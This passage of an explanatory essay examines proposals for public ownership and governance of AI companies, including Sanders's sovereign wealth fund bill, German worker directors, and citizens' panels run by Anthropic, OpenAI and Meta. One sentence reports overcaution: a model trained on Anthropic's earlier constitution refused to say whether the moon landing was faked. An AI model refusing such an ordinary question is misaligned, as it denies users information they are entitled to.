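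A dividend large enough to win people over would have the same drawback as a large windfall payment, because families who relied on it would have a reason to oppose safety rules that threatened it. They might also be slower to object when a company harmed other people. The alignment that supporters want comes from the same incentive as the conflict that Purser fears, so a larger stake would increase both.

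### What say the public would have

OpenAI left the question of votes open, but under the companies' charters, a government with 5 percent of either company's ordinary shares would rarely affect a vote. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and the founders' share outvotes Anthropic's public stock. Congress could demand special shares with a board seat or a veto, but the gift would then look much more like a golden share, and the companies would be less eager to make it.

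Around the time of the 5 percent report, Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the laboratories develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules." On this view, the public doesn't need votes inside the company because it governs through the law. This would be a good answer to critics of a passive fund if the rules already existed, but in the summer of 2026 they consisted largely of the administration's case-by-case decisions about releases.

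The Public Wealth Fund would also serve fewer people than the OpenAI Foundation, since it would pay citizens, presumably American ones, while the Foundation is meant to benefit all of humanity. If OpenAI issued new shares to make up the 5 percent, every existing holder, including the Foundation, would give up a twentieth of its stake. The Foundation's holding is worth about $190 billion, so about $9.5 billion would move from the Foundation to the fund. People outside the United States could not vote for the Congress that controlled the money.

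## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: half the shares and half the votes

OpenAI left open whether the shares in its proposed public fund would carry votes. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to hold half the stock and half the votes in every large AI company. In June 2026, he wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens and push for ones that help them.

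Altman asked to meet Sanders that week. He said he also wanted the public to own stock in AI companies but could not support 50 percent (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership*). Sanders held to that figure because he wanted the public to have power over decisions. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate.

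### The law professors behind the bill

The design comes largely from Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. Sanders cited their work as a basis for the bill, according to TaxProf Blog's *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai and the American Ai Sovereign Wealth* (2026), and Polcz and Bearer-Friend say in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that he took up their framework.

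*Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes a one-time tax that companies owning generative AI would pay in stock instead of cash. Technology companies often lose money for years, as Uber and Amazon did, but their stock has value even then. Issuing new stock also dilutes foreign shareholders, such as a Saudi state fund, whom the United States cannot easily tax directly.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that the companies trained their models on the writing, faces and conversations of the whole public without permission, so the public should be paid back. They cite a small precedent. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people suing the facial recognition company Clearview AI a 23 percent stake in it.

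Sanders went further than the article did. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote that they did not envision a controlling interest for the government, and they left the rate to politicians, though they have since defended his 50 percent rate.

### Which companies would pay

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts four kinds of business:

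- AI data centers
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for those data centers or for training and running models at scale
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that leading models first reached around 2023
- researching or making advanced robots

The bill covers far more than the AI laboratories. Nvidia would owe half of its stock, and so might a maker of warehouse robots with $200 million in sales. A company that only resells access to another company's model could also qualify, because the bill covers distribution.

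Businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products and services would have to report their purchases to the tax authorities, according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That would help expose sellers who claimed not to be in the AI business. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent instead of 50. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept a majority.

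### One hundred new shares

A company would have to issue new shares until the government held half of the total. It could not hand over existing shares instead. The 100-share company would issue another 100, and the founder would still own 60 shares, but out of 200. If the company then paid out $100 million, the fund would receive $50 million, the founder $30 million instead of $60 million, and the investors $20 million instead of $40 million.

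The founder's share of the votes would fall from 60 percent to 30. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a merger or charter change, which requires a majority of the voting stock, but could not approve either alone.

Electing directors is different, because the candidates with the most votes win. If all the other shareholders united behind rival candidates, each side would have 100 votes and the election would be a tie. If any of them didn't vote, as always happens at a listed company with many thousands of shareholders, the fund's candidates would win every seat. Sanders had promised the government "an equal representation" on each board, but his bill requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. At a company with one vote per share, the fund could soon elect the whole board.

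The bill also protects the fund's half from dilution. A company that issued stock to investors or employees would have to issue an equal number of free shares to the fund.

That makes the tax much heavier than the label "one-time" suggests. Suppose OpenAI sold $20 billion of new stock, the amount it is now trying to raise. The company would have $20 billion more in cash, and the fund would be $10 billion richer because it would still own half of the company. That gain would come at the expense of OpenAI's other existing shareholders, since new investors would pay only what their shares were worth after the free issue. In effect, the public would get half of every dollar that an AI company raised.

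This would be very expensive for companies that depend on raising money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect even their milder tax to reduce investment in AI, but they consider that less dangerous than the harm AI is already doing. Supporters who want AI development to slow down would see less investment as a benefit.

### Breaking up the technology companies

Google and Microsoft earn much of their money outside AI. If they paid in stock of the parent company, the public would also own half of their advertising and office software businesses, a drawback that Bearer-Friend and Polcz noted in this form of the tax. The bill therefore orders the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, to make companies separate their AI businesses within 90 days. AT&T's breakup in the 1980s took about two years after the company agreed to it.

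The separation rules would bar an AI company from sharing an officer or director with any organization outside AI, so Vas Narasimhan could not both run Novartis and sit on Anthropic's board. The nine people who serve on both of OpenAI's boards would apparently have to choose one, which critics of the overlap might welcome.

A company in another line of business could not own stock in an AI company either. Amazon and Google would have to sell or spin off their holdings in Anthropic, and Microsoft would have to do the same with its OpenAI stake. It is unclear whether the rule would also apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes grants for medical research.

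### The commission and its directors

The stock would go into a fund under the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate the commission's seven members, subject to Senate confirmation, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labor, and one would represent public safety or national security. Others would need experience in managing public money, in AI or in privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

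Commissioners and their spouses could not own stock in AI companies. The bill also excludes anyone who worked for such a company in the previous two years, and bars commissioners from joining one for five years after they leave.

The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. Both would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals or mention profit beyond keeping companies solvent.

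The fund's directors would have more freedom than those of a public benefit corporation. They could advance the five goals even at the expense of the company and its other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for it. The protection would cover decisions of the whole board, so nobody could sue ordinary directors who voted with them either.

In the earlier example of the model whose testers want three more months, the fund's directors could vote to wait purely for public safety. They could also vote never to sell the model because it would replace too many workers. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the commission to stop decisions that would cause widespread job loss.

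The bill gives workers and the public no right to sue if the commission neglects the goals. Instead, the commission would have to publish, at least every quarter, how it voted on every matter at every company, which is more than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee disclose.

Shareholders rarely vote on the most important decisions, however, because boards make them. The bill calls for a yearly report on what happens in boardrooms, but it appears to contain a drafting mistake. The report covers positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, while another clause bars commissioners from those boards, so under a literal reading the report would be empty. Congress could fix this by changing a word, but the report would still leave out confidential company information, possibly including a board's decision to delay a model.

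### Checking the $1,000

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, values the fund at $7 trillion and puts the first yearly payment at more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is correct, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

The $7 trillion is harder to check, because the press release does not list the companies behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.75 trillion at OpenAI's target valuation, and half of that would support a yearly payment of only about $200 a person. Nvidia, worth about $5 trillion, would add $2.5 trillion. The remaining $3.1 trillion or so would have to come from other chipmakers, data centers, robot makers and the AI businesses of the technology giants, which have no market price because they have not yet been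 split from their parent companies.

The estimate also uses current valuations, but investors would probably pay less for a company's stock once the government held half the votes and its directors could put five other goals ahead of profit.

Even with the full $7 trillion, nobody would have a right to the $1,000. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to approve the spending. Congress could instead use the money for health care, education, housing or the environment, much as Alaska's legislators diverted money from their state's dividend.

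### Where would the cash come from?

The fund would own stock, but most households need cash. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Wilkins and Tucker, who support public stakes, expect dividends to bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations. Splitting $50 billion equally would give each American about $150.

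The commission could use its directors to push for bigger dividends. But other shareholders would own half the stock and receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. OpenAI, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would have to pay out $62.5 billion a year, about three times what it is trying to raise from investors.

The fund could instead sell some of its stock. The bill says only that no payment "shall require the sale" of shares, which seems to leave the commission free to sell, although Roll Call reported that the bill forbids it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, argue that with such a large stake the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That would be true for a few years, but if the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company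 would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years, and its share of the votes would usually fall too.

*Sharing the Algorithm* favors keeping the shares and borrowing against them, though the bill contains no explicit power to do so. Borrowing would preserve the votes, and it would work as long as the shares gained value faster than the debt grew. But it would undo one of the bill's attractions, which is that, according to Sanders's office, the companies and not the federal government would bear the losses if they lost value. That is broadly right for stock that the government received for free and never borrowed against. If the fund had borrowed $350 billion a year for ten years and AI stocks then crashed, it would still owe the debt.

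In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, considers this the main weakness of a plan that relies on revenue. Repeated sales could leave the government with no shares that earn money, and collecting new shares every year could wipe out the private owners' stakes. The $1,000 would therefore have to come from the companies' cash, the fund's votes or borrowed money, at least until AI companies earn enough to pay very large dividends.

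### Shares that exist only to choose directors

Companies would have to issue new stock in each class, in exact proportion to the stock they already have. Otherwise, a company like SpaceX could give the public shares with one vote each while Elon Musk kept shares with ten. Under this rule, the fund would get half of each class, and Musk's share of the votes would fall from 80 percent to 40 percent.

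The rule also appears to cover special governance shares, because the bill defines a corporation's equity as its "stock" and makes no exception for shares without a claim on money. Anthropic would have to issue the fund duplicates of the founders' Class F share and the trustees' Class T share. The fund and the founders would presumably split the Class F votes equally, and the fund would also hold half of the Class A votes, giving it exactly half of the general vote.

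The fund would also have half of the Class T votes, so if it disagreed with the trustees about a director, neither side would have a majority and the sitting director would normally stay. The same would be true of the Foundation's Class N shares in OpenAI, because the bill overrides any approval requirement in a company's charter, including the Foundation's veto over new Class N shares.

Whether this would make AI safer depends on who sits on the commission. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the commissioners would be chosen by elected politicians, but they would manage a fund that millions of households might depend on. The Foundation would also lose half its financial stake, so roughly $95 billion would pass from a charity for all humanity to a fund for Americans.

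### Tax or confiscation?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, cite their Cato Institute colleague Ilya Somin, who calls the plan "a pretty obvious case of confiscation" even if Congress labels it a tax. If the courts agreed, the government would owe the shareholders the stock's market value of $7 trillion, which would defeat the purpose of the bill.

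Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that Congress can use its power to tax to claim property without compensation, and that a tax does not have to be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that the state collected in oyster shells, which it put back into the Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. The court considered the shells ordinary articles of commerce, and the professors think the same is true of stock. They add that issuing new shares does not confiscate anybody's old ones, but this is a weak point because the founder of the 100-share company would lose half of every payout either way.

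They concede that their biggest hurdle is whether stock is fungible, meaning that its units are interchangeable, like dollar bills. Under one Supreme Court opinion, the government is taxing when it demands money and taking when it demands a specific, irreplaceable asset. No court has decided how this distinction applies to publicly traded stock, though financiers often treat such stock as equivalent to cash. OpenAI's stock is not yet publicly traded, and Anthropic's Class T share has no market price and no substitute. So the rule that would give the public half of the special shares is the one most likely to look like a taking.

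Another constitutional rule requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states according to population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies. The bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from that rule. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that the tax economically resembles a property tax, and they say the rule's scope is far from certain.

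### One owner for all the rivals

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that a single public owner would discourage AI companies from competing. It cites the Clayton Act, which bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. That law covers shared directors rather than shared owners. Index funds already own stock in most large rivals, but they do not elect half of each company's board. A fund that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would gain little if one cut its prices to win customers from the other.

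The bill bars the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competing companies. The American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce this, because the fund's directors at every company would pursue the same goals.

If the ban worked, it could block one of the most useful things a common owner could do. A laboratory that holds back a dangerous model for three months may lose customers to rivals that do not wait. With directors at all the laboratories, the commission could ask every laboratory to wait, so none would fall behind. The bill appears to prohibit this because it would coordinate competitors' product releases. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but under his bill the public might have to slow each company separately.

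### Who could fire the commissioners?

The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the equivalent protection for FTC members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that a six-justice majority overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. The ruling leaves similar protections at dozens of other commissions in doubt.

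Sanders could argue that his commission would differ from the FTC, which writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, because it would vote shares and choose directors, as a pension fund does. But the court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that used its votes to impose five statutory goals on an unwilling company would come close to doing that.

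Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition." A new commission would have no such tradition. Its members would also be easier to replace than the Federal Reserve's governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms, because the bill gives all the commissioners five-year terms and does not stagger them.

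Without the protection against removal, a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to follow orders, and the remaining commissioners would control half of the votes at every large AI company. By contrast, Trump's golden share in US Steel covers only a fixed list of decisions at one company. After *Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss the FTC commissioners who would decide how strictly to enforce the breakup rules.

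Congress could add minimum attendance and supermajority rules, which the Congressional Research Service suggests for commissions but the bill lacks. If at least five of the seven commissioners had to approve each vote, the president's party could not act alone, because it could hold only four seats.

Wilkins and Tucker accept that a future administration might use the shares to enrich the president's family or fight environmental standards. They want Congress to oversee how the government votes its shares, as it oversees regulation. They also argue that a flawed institution is worth having because a better government can improve it. Herbert Hoover's administration created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1932 as a patchwork relief agency, and under Franklin Roosevelt it became a major builder of housing and infrastructure. But a bad government would also inherit whatever powers its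 predecessors had built up.

Huddleston and DeHaven share the R Street Institute's worry about government influence over chatbots' answers. They add that a government with a stake in AI companies might gain access to user data it could not otherwise obtain. The bill reserves a commission seat for a privacy expert but does not limit the government's influence over answers or its access to data.

Avi-Yonah thinks voters would blame the government if a company it partly owned caused serious harm, and that this could put politicians off the idea. But this accountability may be one of the stronger arguments for the bill, since voters cannot now remove anyone who runs an AI company. He would prefer a golden share in each leading company, or regulation like that of water and power utilities, where officials supervise service and control prices. Either would give the government power over AI without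 making it depend on AI profits.

### Schneier's alternative

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders share the senator's two aims but would pursue them separately. In their essay on Schneier on Security, they raise the same conflict of interest that critics see in a smaller stake, and add that it would give the government reason to tolerate the exploitation of workers and users and to suppress competition.

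Their essay cites Norway as a warning, but Wilkins and Tucker note that its public fund uses its votes to limit executives' pay and press companies to cut emissions. Either way, Norway is not a close precedent for the Sanders plan. Its fund spreads its money over more than 7,000 companies, so a dispute with any one of them would do it little harm. The AI fund would own half of a single industry, and the government would pay citizens from the proceeds.

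Schneier and his co-author favor sharing the wealth through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use, or a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Either tax would avoid the fund's biggest practical problem because a company would owe it in cash whether or not it made a profit. The government would not need to value shares, sell them or win the argument about confiscation.

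To gain influence over the technology, they propose a public option, meaning AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win customers. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public servants and university researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using public computers that run on renewable energy. They admit it does not perform well enough to seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they consider it far more transparent.

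The tax is more convincing than the public option. A good public model would help people who want an alternative to a private one, but it would not stop a private laboratory from releasing a model that harms people who never use it. Keeping up with the private laboratories would also be expensive. Schneier and his co-author present public AI as a complement to regulation, so regulators would still have to block such releases, which Sanders wants directors to do.

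### The bill in December 2026

The U.S. Senate lists the bill as S. 4825. It had no cosponsors the day after Sanders introduced it, according to Columbia Gorge News. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed it still in committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has embraced a version of the idea, but this bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

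## Worker directors and citizens' panels

Sanders's bill would give the public a say by making it an owner, and would reserve one commission seat for labor. German workers have sat on company boards for decades without owning stock. They hold their seats by law and vote on who runs the company. Since 2023, several AI developers have asked panels of the public how their models should behave, but these panels only give advice.

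### How German workers get board seats

Codetermination gives employees a formal part in governing the company they work for. Large German companies have an executive board, which manages the business, and a supervisory board, which includes worker representatives. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and many company charters also require its approval for large investments.

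The number of seats depends mainly on the size of the company. The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, 2004) lets workers elect a third of the board at companies with more than 500 employees. The main codetermination law, the *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer* (juris, 1976), raises their share to half above 2,000 employees. Both laws exempt companies that mainly pursue certain aims, including charity, science and news reporting. An ordinary German company the size of OpenAI during its crisis in November 2023, when it had about 770 employees, would have had to give its workers a third of the seats.

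Shareholders have more power than workers even when each side holds half of the seats. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority, but if no candidate reaches that, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone and the workers' representatives choose the vice-chair. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote, which the vice-chair never gets. These rules come from the 1976 law, in the English translation on worker-participation.eu (2024).

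Suppose such a board, at a company with 5,000 employees, had to decide whether to hold back the AI model whose testers want three more months. The board would have 12 members. If the six worker representatives voted to wait and the six shareholder representatives voted to release, the first and second ballots would both tie, and the chair would then cast an extra vote for release, making it seven votes to six. The workers would win if they stayed united and persuaded one shareholder representative. Their unity is not certain, because one of their six seats goes to a member of the company's senior staff.

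The same rule applies to hiring a chief executive. An appointment first needs two-thirds of the board, so the workers can reject a candidate at that stage. A committee with two members from each side then has a month to propose someone, after which a simple majority is enough. If the board is still tied, the chair's extra vote decides. Workers can therefore delay an appointment and bargain over it, but they can't block it.

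IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, wants to abolish the chair's double vote. Germany already has a stricter model in coal, iron and steel, where a 1951 law gives workers full parity at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and a neutral member whom both sides accept breaks ties.

Worker directors have limited votes, but their position is secure. A company cannot remove them, and only a three-quarters vote of the employees or their delegates can force out a representative whom employees elected. The law forbids the company from punishing them for their board work. Three employees can challenge a flawed election in court. Managers who dislike the arrangement would have to persuade the German parliament to change it, while an AI company can end a citizens' panel whenever it likes.

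### The 1994 reform

The effects of worker directors are hard to measure by comparing companies with and without them, because the two groups also differ in size and industry. A German reform in 1994 made a fairer comparison possible. Until then, stock corporations not owned by a single family had to give workers a third of the supervisory board, even if they had very few employees. Parliament abolished this rule for small companies that registered on or after August 10, 1994, but kept it permanently for older ones. Two similar companies that registered a few months apart could therefore have different boards.

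In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared stock corporations from the two years before the cutoff with those from the two years after it. The earlier companies were also slightly older, which might itself affect wages, so they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules the reform did not change. If the older limited liability companies paid 1 percent more than the younger ones, for example, they would subtract that 1 percent from the wage gap between older and younger stock corporations.

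The method would fail if founders had delayed registering their companies to avoid worker directors. But politicians agreed on the cutoff at the last minute, and the economists found no unusual rise in registrations after it. They also found that the law was working. Among small listed companies, workers held 29 percent of supervisory board seats at those registered before the cutoff and about 3 percent at those registered after it.

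Using social security records through 2014 and adjusting for differences between workers, the economists estimated that companies with worker directors paid between 0.4 and 2.3 percent more, which they could not distinguish from zero. Their main comparisons rule out a gain above about 4 percent. Pay did not become more equal within companies, and workers did not receive a larger share of the income their companies produced.

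German companies with worker directors had at least 50 percent more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents, than companies without them. This estimate is too imprecise to show that worker directors greatly increase investment, because the true difference could be close to zero. But it is strong evidence against the prediction of Jensen and Meckling (1979), two economists who defended control by shareholders. They predicted that in companies with worker directors, workers would start "eating it up," meaning the firm, until nobody would supply it with capital.

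In an earlier draft, which used a larger set of financial data, Jäger and colleagues reported that worker directors reduced outsourcing. In the revised study, they found no evidence that companies with worker directors employed more or fewer people in food service, cleaning, security and logistics, the jobs that companies most often contract out.

The study's results may not apply to a giant company where workers hold half the seats, because most of the companies studied were small and gave workers only a third. The data also leave out dividends, so the economists could not tell whether the extra investment came at the shareholders' expense.

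### Why the effects were so small

Studies of other countries have reached similar conclusions. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, summarize a study of Finland, which in 1991 gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose somewhat more. Researchers found similarly modest effects after France introduced worker directors at large companies, even though French labor relations are much more hostile. Companies also do not seem to keep their workforces just below the legal thresholds, which suggests that owners do not find worker directors very costly.

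The simplest explanation for the small effects of codetermination laws is that they give workers little power. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reports that worker representatives feel they have little influence over most company decisions other than those about immediate working conditions. Many European companies also consult their workers informally whether or not the law requires it, so a formal seat may add little. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer think the effects could be larger in the United States, where such consultation is less common, but nobody has tested this.

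The one stronger German law, which requires full parity in coal and steel, supports this explanation. Svejnar (1981), cited by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, estimated that full parity raised wages in those industries by about 6 percent. That estimate compares whole industries, which could have diverged for other reasons, so it is weaker evidence than the study of the 1994 reform.

Worker directors may also have influence that does not appear in wage data. Most supervisory board votes are unanimous, possibly because the two sides compromise beforehand. Worker representatives receive the same information as other board members and can warn their colleagues about a plan early. At an AI company, that could matter more than wages, since its researchers are often the first to know that a model is dangerous. But the German research measures pay, investment and productivity, so it does not show whether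 worker directors make companies more careful about the harm their products do to other people.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution," a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the version based on the public's proposals was made.

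A survey company chose participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but its data were too limited to match them by race. The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because these people had given unusable answers in a trial run.

The participants used Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. Each person voted on at least 30 statements before adding any, and together they cast 38,252 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not fulfill. For example, the researchers dropped a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything.

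To choose among the rest, the researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, which produced two groups. They then multiplied each statement's approval rates in the two groups. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 that a statement turned out to need. If everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller group agreed, the statement would score 0.5 and fail, despite the support of more than 80 percent of all participants.

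The scoring gave the smaller group something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the description is fair for people whose views were too rare to form a group. A few dozen participants with an unusual objection would have counted as part of one of the two large groups.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories measured, including disability. The public's model also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked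 whether it was faked, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

Anthropic did not sell the public's model. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The participants therefore had a very small effect on a product that millions of people used. Anthropic had not promised to adopt any of their principles, and in January 2026 it replaced the constitution with a much longer document that its staff had drafted.

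### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Close to 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI chose the winners. Each team recruited its own participants and tested its own method. One used a language model to write a short list of statements representing a group's range of opinions. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. The grants led OpenAI to set up a research team on public input, but no change to ChatGPT is known to have come directly from them.

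That line of work led to a larger exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read or discuss the Model Spec, the document OpenAI publishes to describe how its models should behave.

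OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

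Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI says that proposals to change its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed. The reviewers had good reason to be cautious, because people who judge one answer at a time may not notice, for instance, that a permissive rule would help somebody manipulate voters on a large scale.

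But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the company had understood them. OpenAI acknowledged that so much automation might weaken the process's legitimacy. The exercise changed the wording of a document that guides products with hundreds of millions of users, which is more than most panels achieve. Still, OpenAI's staff made the rules, using what participants had told them about their preferences.

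### Meta's community forums

Meta has gone furthest in having people discuss the questions before they answer. Its community forums use deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organizers survey a representative sample of people, give them information, have them discuss the subject in small groups and then survey them again to see how their opinions have changed.

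In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with users, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Most accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, provided users know what they are dealing with. A forum in October 2024 discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

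Meta organized two more forums in November 2025. Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in one on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that its sample was 503 people in India and the United States. The other was about AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants weighed the benefits of these devices against the data they would have to share, and considered who should decide where people may use AI glasses.

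It is much harder to find out what Meta did with the answers. Meta says it shares the findings with teams across the company to inform their work, and it has promised periodic updates on how each forum affects its decisions. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies, an online publication, that "the commitment is very real." *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) presents the forums as a source of feedback that other companies and governments can also use. None of this obliges Meta to follow a result or to explain why it has not. If Meta did act in line with a result, outsiders could not tell whether the forum had changed the company's plans or endorsed them.

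### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, gives outsiders binding power over a much narrower set of decisions, those about individual posts on Meta's social networks. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. The first members included a former prime minister of Denmark, former judges, journalists and human rights experts. Meta funds the board through a trust.

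Under the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless that would break the law. It must reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days but can reject them. For example, in January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up because it considered the video newsworthy. In June the board overturned that decision and recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

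In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta's Oversight Board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to reverse them.

Meta could make the rulings binding because removing or restoring one post has almost no effect on its business. Letting a panel decide whether to release a major model would be a far larger concession, and no AI developer has made it. But an AI company could easily copy the 60-day rule. If Meta had to respond publicly to each forum's main conclusions, outsiders could at least count how often it rejected them.

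### Who had no say

German codetermination gives workers a modest influence over the companies that employ them, but it does little for anybody else. A translator who loses work because of an AI company's product has no vote at that company. In a 2017 case about the travel company TUI, the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany may also exclude employees of a German group's foreign subsidiaries. At an AI company, the rules would probably leave out many of the people who rate models' answers, since they often work through contractors. Most of the voters would be engineers and researchers, many of whom own company stock.

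The panels were open to only some people outside the companies. Anthropic consulted only Americans who already knew something about AI, OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and everyone in the industry-wide forum on agents lived in India or the United States. Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people could not give everyone else a vote, though it could show developers what a wider public might think.

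The developers also chose the questions, which covered how a chatbot should talk, what it should remember and which topics it should avoid. None of these exercises let participants decide whether to release a model, how fast to develop the next one or who should receive the profits. A German worker director can raise an unwelcome subject at one board meeting and again at the next, but members of a citizens' panel usually have no further role after the final survey and no right to find out what the company did with their answers.

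## Does legitimacy require a share in decisions?

People not represented by worker directors or citizens' panels might one day receive a dividend, but political philosophers disagree about whether the money would settle the complaint that they have no say in decisions.

Suppose an AI company has paid every American $10,000 a year for the past ten years, at a cost of about $3.4 trillion a year. The founders choose the whole board. Nobody outside the company can vote on its decisions, block them or challenge them in court. It has released no dangerous models so far, and most people like it. This company is easier to defend than any real arrangement that shares only money, so an objection that holds against it should also hold against those arrangements.

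### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

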